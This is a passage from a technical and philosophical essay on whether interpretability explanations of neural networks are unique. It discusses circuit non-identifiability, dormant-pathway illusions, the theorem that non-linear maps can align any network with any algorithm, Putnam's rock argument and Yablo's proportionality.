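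In the circuit-first search, a single circuit can also have several interpretations. One circuit in the network with four successful formulas had 24, from six choices of thresholds with four choices of gates for each. Two of these interpretations have the same thresholds and differ only in the output gate. In one, the output is 1 whenever neuron P is off, while the other also requires its neighbour Q to be on. No input turns both neurons off, so both interpretations fit the network's ordinary behaviour. But on the input 1, 1, P is on and Q is off, so giving P its value from the input 1, 0 turns both off. The two interpretations then predict different outputs, so this experiment would eliminate one of them.

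The thresholds vary because the neurons have more than two relevant states. One neuron in the first layer is most active when neither input is 1, less active when one is, and least active when both are. With a high threshold it detects "neither", and with a low one it detects "not both". Both descriptions are true, and they conflict only because the search required every variable to be 0 or 1. A variable with three values, the number of 1s in the input, would capture both.

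Explanations that place the same variable in different neurons look more like a real disagreement. Apparently, either of two neurons in the same network can store "at least one". A simplified network shows how this could happen. Let u and v each be 1 if at least one input is 1, let s be the number of 1s, and let the output be 1 if u + v − s is at least 1. This computes XOR. One explanation has u store "at least one" and s store "not both". The other uses v in place of u. Replacing either variable in an explanation with its value from another input gives the output that explanation predicts, so both explanations have an IIA of 100%.

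If the input is 0, 0 and both u and s are given their values from 1, 0, the algorithm's two steps are both true, so it predicts an output of 1. But the network's sum is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so its output is 0. The explanation that uses v fails in the same way. If u and v together store "at least one", we have to swap all three values. The sum is then 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the output is 1 as predicted. Each of the original explanations included only half of this variable. IIA as Méloux and colleagues define it swaps one variable at a time, so it can't detect the omission. Joint swaps would show how many of their 159 placements are incomplete in this way.

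Méloux and colleagues compare their results to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics. The first uses positions and velocities, the second uses positions and momenta, and they predict the same motions. The comparison fits "at least one, but not both" and "neither both nor none", which we can translate into each other without loss. It doesn't fit the rival output gates, or u and v, because an intervention distinguishes those explanations or refutes them. The figure of 45,543 may therefore reflect how little the criteria test more than any limit on what experiments could establish.

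### Unstable circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can check whether a search keeps finding the same one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) ran this check on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using three standard tasks. They used a fast method that estimates each connection's effect on the output and keeps the connections with the largest effects. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits share by the number that appear in either.

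Rerunning the search on random resamples of the same data gave an average overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.79 for newly generated prompts and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

The choice of settings mattered even more. When the instruction-tuned Llama model had to name a year later than a given one, two versions of the method found circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three (an overlap of 0.086). Yet one disagreed with the full model on 20% of prompts and the other on 19%. On the "John and Mary" task, the circuits also differed greatly, but they disagreed with the model on 69% to 82% of prompts. Because these circuits are such poor explanations, their differences are weak evidence about whether good explanations conflict.

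Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability. More data or a better estimate could remove some of the instability, but non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data. They also calculated the exact effects for GPT-2 Small and found that a connection's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average. Some of the variation is therefore in the network itself, and a single circuit for the whole task may be the wrong kind of explanation.

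### Dormant pathways

One dispute about conflicting explanations began with distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for an algorithm's variables in directions of a layer's activations. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued that DAS can find a direction that controls the output even though the network doesn't use that direction.

The simplest example from Makelov and colleagues is a network that takes a number x and returns it unchanged. It has three hidden values, a = x, b = 0 and c = x, and its output is 2b + c. Changing a has no effect on the output. Changing b would affect it, but b is always 0, so they call it dormant. Only c carries x to the output.

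Suppose someone claims that the sum a + b carries x. We can test this by running the network on input 1 and replacing the sum with its value on input 5, while keeping the difference a − b at 1. The sum is then 5, so a is 3 and b is 2, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as the claim predicts. The swap works because a varies with x, and changing the sum while holding the difference fixed transfers some of that variation to b. If we instead replace both a and b with their values on input 5, they become 5 and 0, and the output stays at 1.

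Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the "John and Mary" task. They tried to make the model behave as if the two names had appeared in the other order. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

| What they swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Main activations after layer 8 |
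|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later computation can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when the part of it that can't influence the output is removed, and swapping the entire MLP slightly helps the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, but they think the model really uses the direction in the main activations.

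They admit that their case isn't conclusive, since nobody has defined the true explanation. The MLP might contain two directions that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel out. They think this unlikely, partly because they also found such directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They concede that the distinction in their three-value example is artificial, because a rotation of the hidden values would give a + b the role of c. But in GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with other components.

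In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argued that DAS explanations still let people predict and manipulate the network. Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute resolved once each side states its goal.

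Makelov and colleagues showed that editing a fact in a language model is nearly equivalent to changing one direction in an MLP, which helps explain why edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Someone who only wants to change the fact can use a dormant pathway, but would be wrong to conclude that the model had stored the fact there.

But even if the goal determines which interventions matter, an explanation must still predict their results correctly. The claim "the sum a + b carries x" predicts that swapping both values completely will change the output, but the output stays the same. Someone whose goal is prediction should therefore reject the claim too, unless they only care about one kind of swap.

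There is also no simple sign of an illusion. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the direction Makelov and colleagues accept also has a larger effect than swapping everything at its location, so the size of the effect alone doesn't indicate an illusion. A learned swap can also activate a dormant pathway while changing the activations no more than a complete swap would, so checking that the activations stay within their usual size won't detect it.

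### Ways to narrow the choice

One response is to accept several explanations and judge them by their usefulness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes that researchers first state which questions about the network an explanation has to answer, what forms it may take, and how they will measure its errors. Which explanation does best is then a matter of fact. If several tie, researchers should report them all rather than pick one arbitrarily. This gives up less than it may seem to, because even someone who believes that a network has one real algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, and the evidence doesn't do that when explanations tie.

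Another response is to choose the simplest explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example where this fails. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A gives every answer correctly, and so does one with only B. Each is simpler than the circuit with both, and we have no reason to prefer one over the other. But if the input is 0 and we force A to 1, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only B predicts 0. The circuit with only A makes the same mistake when we force B to 1. Only the larger circuit predicts both results, so choosing the simplest explanation would have ruled out the correct one.

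This suggests testing explanations with more interventions. Méloux and colleagues want explanations to account for every state of the network and to give causal grounds for whatever they leave out. These requirements can only shorten the list of exact explanations, since failing any test rules an explanation out. They would remove many of the explanations found in the XOR networks and leave those that are harmless rewordings of one another. But in a large network, a backup route may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it.

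The remaining option is to assume something about the network's structure that allows only one answer. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, do this for a method that learns an algorithm's variables from the network's activations, without needing a proposed algorithm first. Each learned variable, or factor, summarises how one group of neurons affects another. Without further restrictions, one could split a factor in two without any observable change. They therefore assume that every factor has anchors, meaning at least one neuron that feeds into that factor alone and at least one that depends on that factor alone. They prove that the wiring then determines the factors, apart from their order. A factor's values can still be relabelled, so "both" and "not both" count as the same variable.

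The small network meets this condition between its hidden layers. The factors are p and q, the mismatches in the two pairs. The neurons h₁ and h₂ feed only p, and h₃ and h₄ feed only q. In the next layer, g₃ depends only on p and g₄ only on q. If we remove g₃ and g₄, the two remaining neurons depend on all four neurons before them, and a single factor, p − q, is enough to explain both. So the parts that the smallest circuit leaves out are the ones needed to identify two separate comparisons from the wiring.

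Saulus and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems with known factors. The learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones when the rules into or out of the factors were linear, and 0.63 when neither was. They also trained five networks to decide whether numbers up to a million are divisible by 6 and looked for three factors among each network's 96 hidden neurons. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. The evidence for divisibility by 3 was much weaker, at 0.32 on a measure that also detects nonlinear relations and on which unrelated properties, such as divisibility by 7, scored at most 0.14. Either the method missed this step or the networks use a shortcut that works only for numbers of this size, and the experiment doesn't show which.

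The user must also specify how many factors to find, and the anchor assumption is hard to satisfy. Hardly any weight in a trained network is exactly zero, so in an ordinary layer nearly every neuron affects every neuron in the next layer. If every nonzero weight counts as a connection, there can be only one factor with anchors between two layers. To find more, the method has to treat weak connections as absent, and the factors it finds may then depend on the cutoff.

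## The proof that a network can be mapped to any algorithm for its task

Whether an algorithm fits a network depends on the alignment map. The maps so far have been simple, such as checking whether two neurons are equal, or rotating a layer and reading off a coordinate. But causal abstraction doesn't require simple maps, and if we allow any map, far too many algorithms may fit. Philosophers faced the same problem when debating whether a rock can be a computer.

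### Rocks that compute

In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for which state follows which. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), David Chalmers illustrates the argument with a rock, observed from 12:00 to 12:07, and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Radiation from outside keeps changing the rock, so it is never in the same total state twice, and each of the seven minutes has its own set of physical states. We then define "A" as any state from the first, third, fifth or seventh minute, and "B" as any state from the other three. By this definition, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton does.

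John Searle made a similar claim in 1992. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes him as saying that, for any program, any sufficiently complex object has some description under which it implements that program.

Chalmers replied that Putnam's map covers only what happened on one occasion. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to go into a B state whenever it was in an A state, however it got there. If the surroundings had been slightly different at 12:03, the rock might have done something else. Most automata also have states that a particular run never visits, and Putnam's map leaves those out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun. We can label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1, like the output of a device that keeps reversing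 its last output. But whether the rock gets warmer from a given temperature depends on the time of day, so we can't use the labels to work out what would have happened under other conditions.

Chalmers then showed that this reply isn't enough. Suppose the rock contains a clock (a part that reliably passes through a series of states) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it). With the dial at 1, we let the clock's states stand for the run that the automaton actually makes. With the dial at 2, we let them stand for a run that starts from a state the first run missed, and we keep adding dial settings until every state is covered. All the "what if" claims are then true. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input, and most objects have both.

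Chalmers's remedy was to require the automaton's state to have several components, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system, with matching causal relations between the parts. Causal abstraction has much the same requirement, since it assigns each variable its own group of neurons.

The remedy drew objections. In *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation*, Brown argues that Chalmers's automata are too powerful, because they can perform any computation in a single step, and that they don't represent algorithms clearly. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited period any open system goes through the same states as an automaton running a given program. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) mentions arguments that a mapping can cover even the full set of "what if" claims, since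 nothing restricts how we define the states.

### The theorem and how its proof works

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a result of this kind for neural networks. Their alignment maps may recode each layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates by any function that can be undone. Each of the algorithm's variables then gets its own coordinates. The theorem has five assumptions:

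1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
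5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task has an alignment map under which all interchange interventions, including those that swap several variables at once, have matching effects in the algorithm and the network. The theorem covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network, although the paper's abstract refers to mapping any network to any algorithm.

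The proof builds the map one layer at a time. It first recodes the states that the layer normally reaches so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole state. Because the layer has lost no information about the input, any one coordinate is then enough to work out the input, and therefore the value of any variable in the algorithm.

An interchange intervention mixes coordinates from two states. The combination doesn't belong to any normal state, so we can choose which activations it stands for. We choose activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer, which exist by the third assumption. A small enough change in the activations doesn't change the answer, so each answer has a continuous region of states. The possible swaps are countable, so we can't run out of activations to assign to them.

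Whoever builds the map has to work out the algorithm's answer to every swap beforehand and choose activations that make the network give that answer, so the network doesn't work it out from the variable's new value. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

The paper argues that the proof's assumptions are realistic. It proves that an untrained transformer with random weights almost certainly loses no information if its numbers have unlimited precision. For trained networks, the evidence is experimental.

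The small network's hidden layers lose the information about whether x₁ equals x₃. The algorithm that compares x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄ is therefore still a false description of the network, whichever map we choose.

But this protection disappears if we insert a layer that copies the four inputs before the first hidden layer. We can recode the copies as four new coordinates: whether x₁ equals x₃, whether x₂ equals x₄, and the values of x₁ and x₂. The recoding loses no information, because x₁ and the first comparison determine x₃, and x₂ and the second comparison determine x₄.

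Suppose the base is 1, 1, 1, 0 and the source is 0, 0, 1, 1. On the base, x₁ equals x₃ but x₂ doesn't equal x₄, so the false algorithm correctly outputs "no". On the source, x₁ and x₃ differ. If we swap that result into the base, both comparisons are "different", and the algorithm outputs "yes". In the network, we keep x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, and the new coordinates give x₃ = 0 and x₄ = 0. The rest of the network receives 1, 1, 0, 0, which contains two matching pairs, so it also outputs "yes".

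The same agreement holds for all 256 combinations of base and source, whichever comparison we swap, so the false algorithm has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. This map is much simpler than the one in the proof, and every swap leads to a state that some real input also produces. Yet no part of the network compares x₁ with x₃, and we make that comparison ourselves when we apply the map.

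### Maps that researchers can learn

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps from data. They compared three kinds: an identity map, which uses the neurons as they are; a linear map, which rotates or reflects them; and a non-linear map, which passes them through a reversible neural network, whose input can always be recovered from its output. They trained the linear and non-linear maps by distributed alignment search (DAS) and then measured IIA on new swaps.

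Their first task was the small network's same-different task, with four numbers for each object. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons until it was more than 99% accurate, and tested three algorithms. The first makes the usual three comparisons. The second stores only the comparison of the first pair and does the rest in one step. The third stores a copy of the first object.

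With linear maps, IIA for the two algorithms that store comparisons dropped substantially in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. This drop suggests that the network keeps the comparisons in its earlier layers and combines them by the third. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to its maximum in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence of where the network keeps or combines the comparisons.

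IIA for the algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing, with all three kinds of map. The theorem still applies to this algorithm in principle. Sutter and colleagues checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activations, so the network seems to keep the necessary information, but in tiny differences between activations. In the first hidden layer, the closest activations were about 0.0006 apart for inputs with the same two comparison results and 0.011 apart for inputs with different results. When the non-linear map was trained on 1.28 million swaps, its IIA stayed below 55% even on those swaps. When it was trained on only 1,000, its IIA on them exceeded 99%, which suggests that the map could memorise a small set of swaps but not a large one.

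Geiger, Harding and Icard point to this difficulty and write that even reversible networks with many layers couldn't learn the required maps. This is true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but such networks did learn maps that fit the other two algorithms.

In the clearest experiment, Sutter and colleagues chose the algorithm each network would use. The task has three pairs, and a, b and c stand for whether each pair matches. The answer is "yes" if a and b are both true, or if b and c are. One algorithm works out "a and b" and "b and c" separately. Another works out "a or c" and then checks b. Both always give the same answer but have different intermediate variables. The researchers trained one network to use each algorithm, with its variables stored in particular neurons of the second layer, and then tested both algorithms there.

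| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | IIA, identity or linear map | IIA, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a and b) or (b and c) | the same | about 100% | about 100% |
| (a and b) or (b and c) | b and (a or c) | about 75% | nearly 100% |
| b and (a or c) | the same | about 100% | about 100% |
| b and (a or c) | (a and b) or (b and c) | about 65% | about 100% |

The simpler maps identify the right algorithm in both networks, and the non-linear map can't distinguish between the two. But the researchers had trained the networks to keep each variable in its own neurons, which is the easiest case for an identity or linear map.

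### Networks that can't do the task

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but some of the experiments succeeded even when it didn't. On the same-different task, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in a network with random weights. Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on the "John and Mary" task, where a language model has to name the person who receives something. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear, and they swapped activations in a middle layer.

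Only the two larger models learn this task, yet a non-linear map aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with untrained models of every size. The map also aligned it with the trained 31M and 70M models, though less accurately than with their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the activations of these small models become concentrated in a few directions, which makes the details harder for the map to use.

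These results make sense if the map itself learns the task. A swap replaces part of a hidden state, and training adjusts the map until the new state produces the right name. The model only has to turn that state into an answer, which it can do without having computed the order of the names.

Using the same sentence as both source and base is a simple way to catch such cases. The swap then puts back the values that were already there, and undoing the map returns the original activations. The model therefore gives its usual answer, which for an untrained model will often be wrong. Random pairs almost never contain the same sentence twice, so a map can have a near-perfect IIA while the algorithm fails to describe the model's ordinary behaviour. Comparing IIA with the model's accuracy without interventions, as Sutter and colleagues do, identifies models that can't do the task, but it doesn't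 help to choose between algorithms for a model that can.

The complexity of the map is more informative. The 410M model starts to learn the task at around training step 3,000. A map with eight layers fits almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers fit perfectly only later in training, and linear maps come close only in the fully trained model. Simpler maps also fit better as networks train on the same-different task. A sufficiently complex map therefore fits almost any of these networks, but training seems to make the algorithm's variable easier to find with a simple map.

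That pattern held for most of the five versions of the 410M model they trained or tested, each of which had a different random starting point. One version never learned the task, and they found no good map for another, possibly because they hadn't tuned the search.

### A circuit that already has the answer

Learned maps are hard to inspect, so an example with a map we can write down is useful. Geiger, Harding and Icard give one with a circuit they call M*. Like the three-comparison algorithm, M* has four inputs, two middle variables and an output, but it uses them differently.

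| | Three comparisons | M* |
|---|---|---|
| First middle variable | B₁: does the first pair match? | D₁: does the first pair match? |
| Second middle variable | B₂: does the second pair match? | D₂: the final answer, straight from the four inputs |
| Output C | 1 if B₁ equals B₂ | a copy of D₂ |

In M*, nothing reads D₁. The circuit works out the answer in one step, copies it to the output, and compares the first pair without using the result. Most people would deny that it uses the three-comparison algorithm.

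However, we can translate M* into that algorithm with a map that loses no information. Let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 if D₁ equals D₂ and 0 otherwise. B₂ then correctly records whether the second pair matches. If the first pair matches, D₁ is 1, and the final answer D₂ is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. If the first pair doesn't match, D₁ is 0, and D₂ is 0 exactly when the second pair matches.

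Interventions translate as well. Suppose we want to set B₁ to 0. In the three-comparison algorithm, B₂ still depends on the second pair as before, and the output becomes 1 exactly when B₂ is 0. In M*, D₁ must therefore be 0, and D₂ must be 1 exactly when x₃ and x₄ differ. D₂'s new rule is the XOR of x₃ and x₄. (The paper's illustration of this case fixes D₁ at 1 and makes D₂ equal to 1 when x₃ and x₄ match, which is the intervention for B₁ = 1.)

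On the input 1, 1, 1, 0, both models answer "no". Setting B₁ to 0 changes the algorithm's answer to "yes". In M*, the translated intervention sets D₁ to 0 and D₂ to 1, so the output is also "yes". Setting only D₁ to 0 leaves the answer at "no".

Reversing B₁ while keeping B₂ always means reversing both D₁ and D₂, and reversing B₂ while keeping B₁ means reversing D₂ alone. Every change to a middle step of the algorithm therefore requires the experimenter to reverse the finished answer in M*. The two models agree perfectly only because the experimenter has put the right answer where the output will copy it.

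A translation of this kind is an exact transformation. But as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, exact agreement doesn't establish where in the network each high-level variable is. In M*, B₂ exists only as a relation between the two middle variables.

### What it would cost to restrict the map

Most researchers already allow only linear maps, and requiring them would exclude M*. Suppose we treat D₁ and D₂ as ordinary numbers and use a linear map to replace B₁ with its value from another input, the source. The new D₂ is then the sum of one number from the source and one from the original input, the base. If the source has B₁ = 1, D₂ should be high when the base has B₂ = 1 and low when it has B₂ = 0, so the base's number must be higher when B₂ = 1. If the source has B₁ = 0, the base's number must instead be lower when B₂ = 1. The base's number doesn't depend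 on the source, so it can't meet both requirements, and no linear map works.

The rule would also exclude the map that compared x₁ with x₃, since no weighted sum of two inputs is 1 when they match and 0 when they differ. But some networks do store variables non-linearly, such as the small recurrent networks that keep a symbol's position in the size of a vector. A researcher who used only linear maps could wrongly conclude that such a network doesn't track position. And a method that assumes linear storage can't be used to test whether storage is linear. Sutter and colleagues think the Pythia results favour linear storage, because the linear map's score follows the model's own accuracy more closely, but they admit that they can't justify this formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too.

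One could allow more complex maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, small models trained to read a property from a network's activations. A complex probe may learn the property itself instead of finding it in the network. Researchers proposed testing how much a probe can memorise, or measuring how long a description it needs, but didn't settle on a standard. Sun and Toneva's definition of representation requires linear maps and also limits how much they may amplify a signal, so that a variable doesn't count as represented if it survives only in tiny, barely detectable differences. But rescaling a neuron doesn't change what a network computes, so whether a variable counts as represented may depend on scale as well as on the computation.

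Another response is to require that the states be natural rather than arbitrary collections. Chalmers considered this objection to Putnam and set it aside because there seems to be no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would support the objection. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that if explaining a system means being able to control it and answer "what if" questions about it, a strange map is as good as any other, because it gives perfect control over every variable in the algorithm. Anyone who rejects such a map needs another reason, such as a separate theory of what the network's states represent.

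Harding's conditions for representation require a network to use a representation, and M* doesn't use D₁. But Geiger, Harding and Icard apply the conditions to the translated intervention instead of to D₁ alone, and M* satisfies the condition about use on that reading. We would have to insist on changing D₁ by itself to exclude M*, and that would also exclude the network that stored its two inputs at an angle of 20 degrees. So the demand for natural states needs a rule that accepts rotations and rejects M*, and linearity is the obvious candidate.

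### Testing the map on new inputs

Another approach allows any form of map but requires it to work on inputs not used to build it. The map in the proof would fail this test because it is a list of prepared answers. Sutter and colleagues tried this on the 410M model by training the map on one set of names and testing it on another. They could no longer find an alignment for the untrained model, even with a complex map. For the trained model, the non-linear map still fitted perfectly and the linear map fitted fairly well.

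This is the best evidence that a trained model has something an untrained one lacks, but the result depends on how new the inputs are. In the main experiment, the test sentences were also new, but the untrained model passed because the names were familiar. On the same-different task, the map for the random network scored over 80% on inputs it had never seen. The non-linear maps that fitted the wrong algorithm in the three-pair task also passed on new swaps. Sutter and colleagues don't know why their maps generalise as well as they do.

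Geiger, Harding and Icard want explanations to generalise more broadly. For example, a child who compares shapes and faces by the three-comparison algorithm, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, should be able to do the task with arrows. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that variables identified with linear maps helped to predict how a model would behave on altered tasks, such as judging whether a price in Turkish lira falls between two numbers. They also want explanations to predict what a system will do after further training.

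This standard does eliminate the algorithm that compares x₁ with x₃. If the objects come in three kinds, 0, 1 and 2, the input 0, 1, 2, 2 has one mismatched pair and one matching pair. The small network correctly answers "no". The false algorithm compares 0 with 2 and 1 with 2. Both pairs differ, so it answers "yes".

But new inputs can't eliminate the three comparisons as an account of M*. If M* works out the right answer for every kind of object, it always gives the same answers as the three comparisons, so the translation always works too. After further training the two might give different answers, but that depends on how the system learns, which the description of M* doesn't specify. A requirement to generalise therefore tests whether an explanation will be useful for prediction. It can reject a map that someone has fitted to a few inputs, but not every map that attributes steps to a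 system that doesn't perform them.

### Accepting that implementation is cheap

Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to say that a system implements an algorithm if there is any translation at all that makes the two agree, and that some true claims of this kind explain very little. They also see a constructive side to the theorem, since its proof is in principle a recipe for controlling a network through the variables of whatever algorithm we like. They compare it to theorems showing that any agent that performs well enough must contain some internal model. Those theorems also leave the form of the model unspecified.

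This position is consistent, and it explains why people disagree about M*, where the translation is correct but uninformative. But it takes away most of the meaning of "implements". If a network meets the theorem's assumptions, saying that it implements a given algorithm adds nothing to saying that it solves the task. Faithfulness then can't be the same as implementation, because an explanation can be true in this sense and still describe steps that only the map carries out. The disagreement becomes one about which explanations are good, and Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that this depends on what people want to predict and what they already know.

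In *Abstract Procedures and the Physical World*, Schweizer and Jablonski (2013) accept the arguments of Putnam and Searle and conclude that carrying out a procedure is something an observer ascribes to a physical system, not a property of the system. This conclusion is too strong for neural networks. No observer can find a comparison of x₁ with x₃ in the original small network's hidden layers by choosing a different map. No map can recover information that a network has discarded, and the theorem avoids this limit only by assuming that the network discards nothing.

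When a network keeps all its information, a high IIA has to be compared with a baseline. The same kind of map, trained on the same amount of data, should score lower on a rival algorithm or on an untrained copy of the network. In the experiment with three pairs, the linear maps pass this test, scoring about 100% for the right algorithm and 75% or 65% for the wrong one. The non-linear maps don't, because they score about the same for both.

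## Whether any level of description is privileged

Restricting the maps rules out some false algorithms, but the small network still has four true descriptions: its weights, its features, its circuit and the three comparisons. A sceptic could use this to argue that no explanation of a network is simply faithful:

1. A network has true descriptions at several levels.
2. These descriptions posit different parts and steps.
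3. A faithful explanation states the parts and steps by which the network really produces its output.
4. No fact independent of the choice of level determines which parts and steps are the real ones.
5. So no explanation is faithful without qualification.

Smolensky might have rejected premise 1, because he held that only descriptions of a network's individual units are exact. He may be right about many trained networks, but the three comparisons are exact for the small network on its sixteen inputs.

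Premise 2 is true, but descriptions with different steps need not conflict. *Mathematical Informatics* (Seiller, 2026) gives the example of Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. One version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, and another divides them and keeps the remainder. Repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder, so every program that follows the subtraction version also follows the remainder version. The reverse isn't true, because a program can find remainders in other ways. In the same sense, the small network follows both its circuit and the three comparisons.

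The sceptic therefore needs "really" in premise 3 to mean that only one set of parts and steps can be the real one. If a faithful explanation only has to predict the results of stated interventions, descriptions at several levels can be faithful. On that reading, supporters of causal abstraction already accept the conclusion, since they hold that a claim of faithfulness is incomplete without a map and a set of interventions. Anyone who wants to call an explanation faithful without specifying these has to reject premise 4 and find a privileged level.

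It isn't obvious what would count as a privileged level, because "level" has several meanings. Woodward discusses three in *Downward Causation and Levels*. Levels can depend on which things are parts of which, which details we can ignore when explaining something, or which calculations people can manage. The first two can differ in chemistry. Nuclei and electrons are both parts of molecules, but chemists can ignore nearly everything that happens inside a nucleus, while the behaviour of electrons is crucial. Woodward thinks privileging one of these meanings would seem arbitrary.

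### The case for the weights

The weights determine everything else about the network, so anyone who has them can work out the features and the circuit, and can check whether the three comparisons fit. But nobody can recover the weights from the comparisons, because the network makes the same comparisons with 0.01 in place of 0.99. This suggests that the weights produce the network's behaviour and the other descriptions only summarise what the weights do.

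Kim's exclusion argument about the mind can support this view. Suppose someone is in pain and winces. Activity in the nervous system is enough to cause the wince. An effect can have two sufficient causes, as when two bullets hit a target at the same moment, but it would be strange if every wince were a coincidence of this kind. Kim concluded that pain cannot cause the wince unless it is identical to something physical.

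The same reasoning applies to the small network. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, h₁ is 1 and the other three neurons in its layer are 0. Given the weights, these values are enough to produce the answer "no". The fact that the first pair differs then seems to contribute nothing more to causing the answer, unless "the first pair differs" is just another name for the state of h₁ and h₂.

The weights aren't the lowest level either. Ned Block objected to Kim that if lower-level causes take causal power from higher-level ones, that power drains from each level to the one below, and drains away completely if there is no lowest level. Kim replied that his argument applies to a property and the state that realizes it in the same object, not to a whole and its smaller parts.

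That reply doesn't show that the weights are privileged. A pattern of electric charge in a memory chip realizes a weight of 0.99, and the charge is enough to produce whatever the weight produces. Anyone who uses Kim's argument to privilege the weights over the comparisons should therefore privilege the charge over the weights, but few people would look to the charge to explain why the network answered "no".

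### Red, scarlet and 0.99

Stephen Yablo (1992) argued that a general cause and a more specific one need not compete. In his example, retold in The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), a pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck at red targets and no others. She pecks at a scarlet target. Scarlet is a way of being red, so the two colours aren't rival causes. But "red" is the better answer to what caused the peck, because Sophie would have pecked at any other shade of red.

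Yablo called such a cause proportional to its effect. Its definition has two conditions:

- If a more general property had been present without this one, the effect would not have occurred.
- If this property had been present without some more specific version of it, the effect would still have occurred.

"Red" meets both conditions. Sophie would not have pecked at a target that was coloured but not red, and would have pecked at a red one that wasn't scarlet. "Scarlet" fails the first, because Sophie would still have pecked at a red target that wasn't scarlet.

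According to The Brains Blog, Yablo thought it false in this case that the scarlet colour caused the peck. In *Explanatory autonomy*, Woodward (2018) says that Yablo did not make proportionality a condition of truth. Woodward himself thinks the claim about scarlet is true but leaves out part of what the pecking depends on.

In the small network, the weight w = 0.99 that the output neuron subtracts is like the colour scarlet. We can ask which range of values of w is proportional to each result.

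| Result | Proportional cause |
|---|---|
| All sixteen answers are right | w is at least 0 and less than 1 |
| "No" on 1, 0, 1, 1 | w is less than 1 |
| "Yes" on 1, 0, 1, 0 | w is at least 0 |
| An output of exactly 0.01 on 1, 0, 1, 1 | w is 0.99 |

An explanation of the answers is too specific if it includes the exact value of 0.99, but we need that value to explain the output of 0.01. Proportionality therefore doesn't always favour a higher level. The level it favours depends on what we want to explain.

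Woodward discusses a counterexample to Yablo's idea by Laura Franklin-Hall, who describes the target with a variable that has only two values, scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the variable matches the pecking perfectly, but it leaves out every other colour. Woodward therefore proposes that, other things being equal, we should prefer the explanation that more fully represents what the effect depends on, without implying any dependence that doesn't exist.

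This criterion also helps to choose between the three comparisons and the description that only counts mismatched pairs. Franklin-Hall worried that proportionality would favour lumping all causes of an effect together, such as "a red target, or a tickle under the chin, or electrical stimulation of the brain". Woodward replies that an experimenter can tickle the pigeon without changing the target, so these are separate variables, and an explanation that merges them loses information. Likewise, an experimenter can change the first comparison in the small network without changing the second, and only the description with three comparisons represents this.

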